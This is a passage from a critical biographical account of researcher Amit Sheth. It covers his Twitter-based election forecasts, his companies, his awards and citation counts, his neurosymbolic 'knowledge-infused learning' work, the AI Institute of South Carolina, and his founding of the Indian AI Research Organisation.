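The NSF gave about $250,000 in two grants to prepare Twitris for the market. Sheth and James Mainord, a manager at the investment firm Ikove Venture Partners, founded Cognovi Labs in February 2016 to sell Twitris under an exclusive licence from Wright State. The university received shares in Cognovi. Sheth dates the licence to October 2016 on his website, so the company may have started before the agreement was final. The Dayton Daily News reported after the US election that Cognovi was not yet profitable, and that Mainord had mentioned one customer without naming it.

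### The Brexit and Trump forecasts

Cognovi's best-known claim is that Twitris predicted both the result of the Brexit referendum on June 23, 2016, and Donald Trump's election that November, when most polls indicated the opposite outcomes.

For Brexit, the team analysed opinions on Twitter, and Mainord announced the forecast in a LinkedIn post. Reports disagree about the timing: Dayton Daily News' *WSU lab works to mine social media posts* put the forecast six hours before media reports confirmed the result, while Wright State University later said it came before voting ended. Polls closed at 10 pm and British broadcasters called the result at about 4:40 am, so the newspaper's account would put the forecast at about 10:40 pm, after voting ended but before any area had declared its count.

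The Brexit result was also easy to predict from Twitter. De Montfort University's *How do tweets map onto the Brexit vote* found that Leave won on social media by a much larger margin than in the referendum, so a simple count of tweets would have picked the winner but greatly overstated the margin. CORDIS's *EU researchers saw Brexit coming* reported that a European project, SENSEI, had made the same prediction as Cognovi from over six million online conversations, and two polling companies, Opinium and TNS, had Leave narrowly ahead in their last polls.

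The American forecast is better documented. The times and figures below come from the Dayton Daily News and Cognovi Labs' press release, *Twitter Analytics Startup Predicts Trump Upset in Real-Time* (2016).

| November 8, 2016 | What Sheth or Cognovi posted |
|---|---|
| Morning | Sentiment splits 50.3% for Clinton and 49.7% for Trump |
| 1:00 pm | Florida does not look good for Clinton: Trump leads on volume and joy, Clinton on sentiment |
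| 4:48 pm | Among people who say they have voted, Trump has 75% of the volume and Clinton has higher sentiment, a "confusing signal overall" |
| 8:30 pm | Republicans will keep the Senate |
| 9:22 pm | Clinton's path to victory seems harder than Trump's |

The Florida post is the strongest evidence for Twitris. Sheth published it while people were still voting, it went against most expectations, and Trump won the state by 1.2 percentage points. But Sheth hedged it by writing that early votes might favour Clinton and that the state would "need close monitoring".

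The claim about the presidency is weaker. Wright State University said that Sheth and his collaborators had predicted Trump's victory hours before polls closed, but at 4:48 pm Sheth still found the signal confusing. By the time of his 9:22 pm post, polls had closed in most states and their counts were public. Similarly, Sheth and Mainord said they made the Senate call early on election day, but the post the company quotes is from 8:30 pm.

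Cognovi also called its morning figures "remarkably prescient", because Clinton then had 50.1% of the votes counted for the two candidates. Her final share was 51.1%, a lead of 2.2 points, while the sentiment split had suggested a lead of 0.6. There is no obvious reason why a share of positive feeling should match a share of the vote.

A more serious problem is that the measures disagreed. Ebrahimi, Yazdavar and Sheth (2017) wrote in *On the Challenges of Sentiment Analysis for Dynamic Events* that sentiment favoured Clinton in the early hours, while emotion showed more support for Trump. They considered emotion the better guide to whether people act, and called it the key to their success. That may be true, but they could have credited sentiment instead if Clinton had won. To test the idea properly, they would have had to choose the measure and a rule for interpreting it before the election.

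Ebrahimi and colleagues reported that the tweets were hard to classify. They trained a separate program for each candidate, because the same tweet can be good for one and bad for another. Their best conventional program for Clinton scored 0.64 on the F-measure, which combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of relevant tweets it found, and has a maximum of 1. A neural network did better, though they don't give its score. Only 43% of tweets with the hashtag #ImWithHer were positive about Clinton, and 27% used it sarcastically. New scandals and slogans also made the programs outdated, so the team retrained them every few days.

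Sheth argued that social media was more useful than exit polls because it supplied more opinions and people had no reason to lie there. Cognovi analysed over 60 million tweets, but Twitter's users were not a cross-section of voters, so even a sample that large could still be misleading. PsyPost's *Twitter polls exhibit large pro-Trump bias* reports on a study of 1,753 polls that users ran on Twitter before the 2016 and 2020 elections. The polls leaned heavily towards Trump, who won in 2016 and lost in 2020. They differ from Cognovi's data, but they suggest that a strong showing for Trump on Twitter was weak evidence that he would win.

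Two correct calls are too few to show whether the method can predict elections. Tossing a coin would get both right 25% of the time, and a method that picks the winner in 80% of elections would get both right 64% of the time. The two successes therefore favour such a method over the coin by a factor of only about 2.6. Both results were also upsets, so anyone who always backed the underdog would have done just as well.

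Ebrahimi and colleagues list the 2012 US election as a third success, but the study they cite for it is about that year's Republican primaries. A longer record matters because similar methods have often failed. Gayo-Avello (2012), in *A meta-analysis of state-of-the-art electoral prediction from Twitter data*, reviewed a test in which counting tweets and a simple sentiment analysis each picked the winner in only three of six American races. He complained that researchers wrote up their predictions after the event and rarely published failures. Sheth made the Florida call in public and in advance, but there is no complete list of the forecasts his team attempted, so some failures may have gone unpublished.

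Later research was somewhat more favourable to machine learning. Skoric, Liu and Jaidka combined 74 studies in *Electoral and Public Opinion Forecasts with Social Media Data* (2020) and found that predictions from social media were on average less accurate than polls. They put the average error of machine-learning sentiment analysis at 3.6 percentage points, which is three times Trump's margin in Florida, and that of methods that look words up in a list at 6.4.

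### Clinical language software

ezDI, the other company Sheth founded in Ohio, sold software for reading medical records. American hospitals have to translate doctors' notes into standard codes in order to bill for treatment. ezDI's program ezCAC, which it released in 2013, helps with this by analysing the text of the notes, and a companion program, ezCDI, is meant to improve the notes themselves. Here the money also went from the company to the university: ezDI paid Kno.e.sis $125,000 in 2014–15 for research on cardiology records. Sheth was one of eight inventors on a related patent application in 2016.

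### Fellowships, awards and citations

Four professional societies have elected Sheth a fellow.

| Society | Class | From the citation |
|---|---|---|
| Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) | 2006 | "contributions to information integration and workflow management" |
| Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) | 2018 | "semantics and knowledge-based techniques to transform diverse data into insights and actions" |
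| American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) | 2018 | "information integration, distributed workflow, and semantics and knowledge-based big data analytics" |
| Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) | 2020 | "contributions to data semantics and knowledge-enhanced computing" |

The IEEE's board elected Sheth in November 2005 as part of the class of 2006, which is why both years appear. The IEEE fellowship recognised work he did before he came to Ohio, and he received the ACM fellowship after he left. Wright State University and Sidney Daily News' *Wright State researcher named Fellow* (2018) confirm the IEEE, AAAI and AAAS fellowships, while the ACM citation comes from his own list. AAAI elects five to eight fellows a year, according to Sidney Daily News, and AAAS elects several hundred.

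In 2023 the IEEE Computer Society gave Sheth its W. Wallace McDowell Award for work on "information integration, data and service semantics, and knowledge-enhanced computing". The Semantic Web Science Association had recognized a specific piece of Kno.e.sis research in 2020, when it chose a paper on matching ontologies, by Prateek Jain, Sheth and others, as the one from its 2010 conference that deserved recognition ten years later.

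Sheth and his universities also often cite his *h-index*, the largest number *h* such that *h* of a researcher's papers have at least *h* citations each. His was 87 in December 2014, with over 29,500 total citations, and 97 in January 2018, with more than 38,700. Wright State ranked him 68th in the United States by this measure in 2017, and the website Research.com ranked him in the top 50 in 2022.

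These figures show that other researchers have used his work heavily for decades, but not what they used it for. In 2014 his survey of federated databases with Larson had over 3,000 citations and his survey of workflow management over 2,000, together about a sixth of his total. Researchers often cite a survey for background or definitions, whether or not they build on the authors' own results. Rankings by h-index also favour long careers, because the number doesn't fall when a researcher stops publishing. They give Sheth as much credit for the sensor article with 22 authors as for a paper he wrote alone.

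## The AI Institute of South Carolina and the move into Indian AI research, 2019–2026

AIISC began as a proposal for the Excellence Initiative, a funding competition that the University of South Carolina opened in 2018. Hossein Haj-Hariri, the dean of engineering and computing, consulted the other deans and proposed a university-wide AI institute. The university had already identified Sheth as a possible director, so he helped shape the proposal. He recalled in his IEEE Computer Society interview that it ranked first.

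He said one requirement for the job was an h-index above 100, which few researchers willing to move could meet. His own had been 97 that January. It had reached 100 by May 2019, if Haj-Hariri was right that more than 100 of his papers had at least 100 citations each.

*Turning big data into smart data* (Horn, 2019) described the university's plan. The institute would receive $1 million a year for five years, and the university would spend another $2–3 million renovating the top floor of its former law school. About 45 faculty members already did some AI research. Haj-Hariri's college planned to hire five AI specialists for its computing departments and up to five for its other departments. The institute also wanted an ethicist to study potential harms and invasions of privacy. Sheth worked there one-fifth time until August 2019, when he started full time.

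On his own page, AI Institute@UofSC, Sheth calls AIISC the first university-wide AI initiative in the US Southeast. Sexton (2020), in *Intelligence, all over campus*, described it as "among the first in the Southeast" to include a wide range of colleges and departments. Her weaker claim is safer because she was writing for the university, which had good reason to say the institute was first.

### Growth and a new director

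The institute grew quickly, mostly on outside grants. In early 2023 it had over 40 researchers, according to the University of South Carolina's *Amit Sheth*, and grants paid for nearly 30 doctoral students. Sheth puts the cost of a doctoral student at over $50,000 a year, so 30 would cost about $1.5 million, more than the university's annual contribution under the 2019 plan.

He also said in the interview that the institute had grown "despite less investment than originally promised", but didn't say what was missing. It may have been staff, since by early 2023 he had helped recruit five new faculty members, while the plan had allowed for up to ten across the college. The university's article doesn't mention an ethicist. In that article, Sheth complained that he could fund more students but had no space for them.

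Sheth was director until September 2023, according to his own page. By autumn 2024 the director was Homayoun Valafar, who also chaired the computer science department. The University of South Carolina's *AI Institute aims to assist in research activities and increased awareness* gave a much lower headcount that year.

| When | Whose count | Researchers | Faculty | Doctoral students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
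| Early 2023 | The university's | Over 40 | Sheth and five recruits | Nearly 30 |
| August 2023 | Sheth's | Around 50 | Six, and two research faculty | Over 30 |
| Autumn 2024 | The university's | More than 25 | Six affiliated | Not given |

The number of faculty hardly changed, so the drop must be mainly among students and postdocs. Some of them may have left, or the later count may have used a narrower definition.

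Valafar described a more practical institute that would help the rest of the university use existing tools. He said real foundational research in AI came mostly from companies such as Google and Tesla. Sheth's group, which is still part of the institute, describes its work as both foundational and applied, and now calls itself the Sheth Gurukul on the institute's website. A gurukul was a residential school in ancient India where a teacher looked after his pupils until they graduated. Sheth has said he adapted some of its principles: applicants often work with him as interns for several months before he accepts them, and he then expects a long commitment on both sides.

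### Knowledge-infused learning

Sheth started the group's main line of research in 2016, while he was still in Ohio. A neural network learns from examples by adjusting a very large number of weights, and it is hard to tell from them why it gave a particular answer. Doctors and nurses often distrust such systems for that reason, and because the recommendations may not follow the practice guidelines that staff must follow. Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit knowledge such as rules, ontologies or knowledge graphs. Sheth calls methods that build this knowledge into the network "knowledge-infused learning", and he distinguishes three depths at which they can do so.

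Suppose a patient with chronic kidney disease asks a health assistant whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore back. A medical knowledge graph records that ibuprofen belongs to a class of painkillers called NSAIDs, and that NSAIDs can make kidney disease worse.

Shallow infusion converts the graph into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for related things, and adds them to the network's input. The list for ibuprofen will resemble the list for naproxen, another NSAID, so what the network learns about one drug can help with the other. Sheth considers this method crude but computationally efficient. The conversion loses detail, so the embeddings may link ibuprofen to kidney disease without showing whether the drug treats or aggravates it.

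Semi-deep infusion adjusts attention, the part of the network that sets how strongly each word affects the interpretation of the others. The link in the graph between NSAIDs and kidney disease can strengthen the connection between "ibuprofen" and "kidney" in the patient's question, even if the two words rarely appeared together in the training examples.

Deep infusion goes further by supplying different layers of the network with knowledge at different levels of abstraction, as Sheth, Manas Gaur and two colleagues described in *Shades of Knowledge-Infused Learning for Enhancing Deep Learning* (2019). An early layer might receive the fact that ibuprofen is an NSAID, and a later one the fact that NSAIDs are risky for people with kidney disease. Engineers have to match each piece of knowledge to the right layer, which is difficult because the layers aren't labeled by what they represent. Sheth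 acknowledged in 2023 that the two deeper forms of infusion need more careful alignment than the shallow one.

All three forms can make a good answer more likely, but the network still produces its answers from learned weights, so it can still give a bad one. A guideline that must never be broken needs a separate check. For example, a program can read the assistant's draft reply, pick out the drug, and compare it with the patient's conditions. If the draft recommends an NSAID to a patient with chronic kidney disease, the program blocks the draft and tells her to ask her doctor. A nurse can read the rule, and the hospital can change it without retraining the network.

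Such a check will miss the danger if the patient hasn't mentioned her kidneys, or if she writes "Advil" and the program's vocabulary doesn't include brand names. The rule also explains only why the program blocked a reply, not how the network came to write it, which is the harder part of the problem Sheth set out to solve. In its 2023 article, the university credited his team with "explainable, safe and ultimately more trustworthy AI" for health care, but gave no error rates or comparisons with other systems.

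Gaur was one of Sheth's main collaborators in this work. Sheth lists a 2021 best-paper award from *IEEE Internet Computing* for an article he wrote with Gaur and Keyur Faldu on whether knowledge graphs can make deep learning easier to interpret. Kaushik Roy wrote *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2023) with Sheth and Gaur. In his interview, Sheth referred readers to it for an overview of the field.

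### Safety and hallucination

By August 2023 Sheth was calling AI safety a key area of his group's work. He thought public concern was well justified, and mentioned that year's open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development and Geoffrey Hinton's resignation from Google. His own examples mostly involved misuse. He said generative AI made it easier to produce and spread fake news, disinformation and abuse, and that people found it hard to tell whether they were dealing with a machine. He attributed the technical side of the problem to the opacity of neural networks.

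His remedy was to build guardrails from the policies, regulations and guidelines that people doing the same job already have to follow. His team was working on assistants bound by clinical guidelines, and on a mental health assistant that would avoid words likely to harm a patient and adjust how much empathy it expressed. The approach suits systems with a narrow job and written rules. It works less well against disinformation, because the people who spread it choose their own software and can leave out the guardrails. It also does little about Hinton's larger worry that people could lose control of systems more intelligent than themselves. Even in the clinic, avoiding certain words offers weak protection, because an assistant can give dangerous advice in gentle language.

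Amitava Das worked with Sheth on hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. Both were among the eight researchers, led by Vipula Rawte, who proposed a Hallucination Vulnerability Index in *The Troubling Emergence of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023). The team prompted 15 models with true statements from *New York Times* tweets and false ones from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and collected 75,000 passages, or 5,000 per model. Human annotators graded the hallucinations as mild, moderate or alarming and sorted them into six types, including wrong numbers, wrong places and invented people. The index uses these results to give each model a score, which is higher for models more prone to hallucinate. The score combines two faults that a hospital would want to know about separately, distorting true statements and elaborating on false ones. The ranking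 covers only models that existed in 2023.

### The claim about reasoning

In the same interview, Sheth argued for neurosymbolic AI on the grounds that neural networks gave poor support to two classes of capability. The first was explainability, interpretability and safety, and the second was the kind of understanding, grounded in knowledge of the world, that leads to higher levels of conceptualisation and reasoning. He predicted that neurosymbolic AI would prove better than generative AI, just as search with a knowledge graph had proved better than search without one.

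Sheth's claim about reasoning has not held up well. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Fable, a general model from Anthropic, had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample was highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Weak results from general models no longer support the argument that they are confined to classification, prediction and recommendation, which Sheth called lower-intelligence tasks.

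Explicit rules still have a place in this work, though not the one Sheth proposed. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerned paths along the edges of high-dimensional polyhedra. The researcher Sophie Huiberts reported in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026) that the disproof had passed Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof against fixed logical rules. The symbolic software verified an argument that a neural network had found, much as a guideline check would verify a reply to a patient. This arrangement suits mathematics because a proof, unlike medical advice, can be checked completely.

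His complaint about opacity has held up better. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Better reasoning has not made the models easier to inspect and may have made them harder to inspect.

### C3AN

The latest version of Sheth's approach is C3AN, which stands for custom, compact and composite AI with a neurosymbolic design. A custom system serves one field, a compact one is small enough to run cheaply, and a composite one combines several specialised parts. In a hospital, a small language model might interpret a patient's question, a knowledge graph supply the facts about her drugs, and a rule checker apply the guideline. The group says C3AN addresses fourteen "foundational elements" that the next generation of AI needs, and aims it at companies with high-value,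 critical tasks. Its summary of the design gives no test results. A fair test would compare the errors and total cost of such a system, including updates to the graph and rules, with those of a large general model that has access to the same guidelines. Taalee, the search company Sheth started in 1999, also had the expense of keeping its tables of players and teams up to date.

### The Indian AI Research Organisation

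C3AN became the technical programme of an institute in India. Sheth said in an undated interview for BITS Pilani's *Pioneering Paths* that he had long wanted to help develop a research culture in India and had urged Prime Minister Narendra Modi, whom he had known for more than 50 years, to support research universities. He also gave the opening talk on AI at a conference of the country's top state officials, which Modi chaired. He argued that India could do more than follow the West, and proposed neurosymbolic AI as a way to do so.

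On December 30, 2025, DeshGujarat's *Gujarat to set up Indian AI Research Organization at GIFT City* reported that Gujarat's chief minister had approved IAIRO in principle. The organization was to start work on January 1 in GIFT City, a business district near Gandhinagar, as a partnership between the state, the central government and the Indian Pharmaceutical Alliance, which represents large drug companies. The press release for its launch names the Indian Pharmaceutical *Association* instead, apparently by mistake.

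The budget is about 300 crore rupees over five years, or roughly $33 million at the exchange rate of the time. Asianet Newsable's *Gujarat to launch Indian AI Research Organization (IAIRO) in 2026* reported that each of the three partners would pay a third. The Alliance was to contribute 25 crore in 2025–26, a quarter of its share. IAIRO's average annual budget would be more than six times what South Carolina promised AIISC each year, although the Indian figure is an estimate and has to cover a new organisation's running costs as well as research.

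The government's announcement resolves most of the confusion about IAIRO's legal form. Deccan Herald's *Gujarat govt grants approval to establish Indian AI Research Organization* quotes the announcement as calling IAIRO a non-profit institute under Section 8 of the Companies Act. Under Indian law, a Section 8 company can have share capital, but it must spend any profit on its stated purposes and cannot pay dividends. IAIRO could therefore be both a non-profit and a company limited by shares.

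IAIRO formally launched in New Delhi on January 30, 2026, and Sheth published a position paper with the launch, *Sovereign AI for India's Strategic Autonomy*. According to Business Today's *India launches IAIRO to move from AI strategy to sovereign execution* (2026), the paper calls on India to strengthen its autonomy by developing its own AI systems. Sheth said at the launch that India's AI future should be "built in India, for India, and governed by Indian institutions".

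The Week's *India Signals Shift from AI Vision to Sovereign Execution* (2026), an unedited copy of the launch press release, explains how IAIRO plans to do this. It will build small neurosymbolic models for particular fields rather than large consumer chatbots, which Sheth thinks take enormous resources and are quickly becoming a commodity. It also plans to house entrepreneurs and help them start companies. The release compares the ambition to what ISRO, the national space agency, did for space. Sheth interned at ISRO twice as a student. Small models are also the only kind IAIRO could realistically train on 60 crore rupees a year, so the strategy fits the budget even if the technical argument for it is wrong.

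Other researchers take a less ambitious view of autonomy. *Sovereign AI* (2025) treats sovereignty as a matter of degree and finds India stronger in data and computing power than in models of its own, which supports Sheth's choice of where to work. But it also concludes that countries will gain sovereignty through "managed interdependence" rather than isolation. IAIRO looks much like this in practice. Its advisers include engineers from Google, OpenAI and Amazon, and its first foreign university agreement, for five years with Penn State, took effect on February 6.

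Two agreements with Indian institutes followed in the summer. ANI's *IIT Gandhinagar Partners with IAIRO to Boost AI Research and Talent* (2026) reported on July 30 that IAIRO and IIT Gandhinagar, an engineering institute next to GIFT City, would apply for grants together, run short courses, jointly supervise doctoral students, and seek outside money to build computing facilities. On August 4, Odisha Diary's *BITS Pilani and Indian AI Research Organisation Sign MoU* (2026) reported a similar agreement on research, education, and innovation with BITS Pilani, where Sheth earned his first degree.

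All three partners had existing ties to IAIRO or its director. Rajat Moona, the head of IIT Gandhinagar, sits on IAIRO's board, and Vasant Honavar of Penn State is one of its scientific advisers. The agreements make it easier to find students and laboratories, but they are little evidence of whether institutions without such ties want to work with IAIRO. None of the announcements describes a finished model or product.

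The founding team also includes people from outside Sheth's research group, among them Ramesh Jain, a pioneer of multimedia computing; Dev Niyogi, who holds a UNESCO chair on AI, water and cities; and two managers with experience at technology companies. Ahmedabad University announced the appointment of Sanjay Chaudhary, one of its associate deans, in *Professor Chaudhary Joins the Founding Leadership of National AI Initiative, IAIRO* (2026). He now runs IAIRO's collaborations and operations.

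Sheth remained a professor of computer science and engineering at the University of South Carolina after becoming founding director of the Indian AI Research Organisation (IAIRO). Sharma (2026) introduced him with both titles in February, in *Indian AI Research Organisation's Founding Director, Dr Amit Sheth, In Conversation*. The university's staff directory entry, *Amit Sheth*, also lists him as a professor, but without the NCR Chair that appears on his own page. By July, ANI was calling him founding director and chief executive of IAIRO. According to the launch press release, he had recently returned to India after more than 44 years in the United States. It is unclear how he divides his time between the two jobs.
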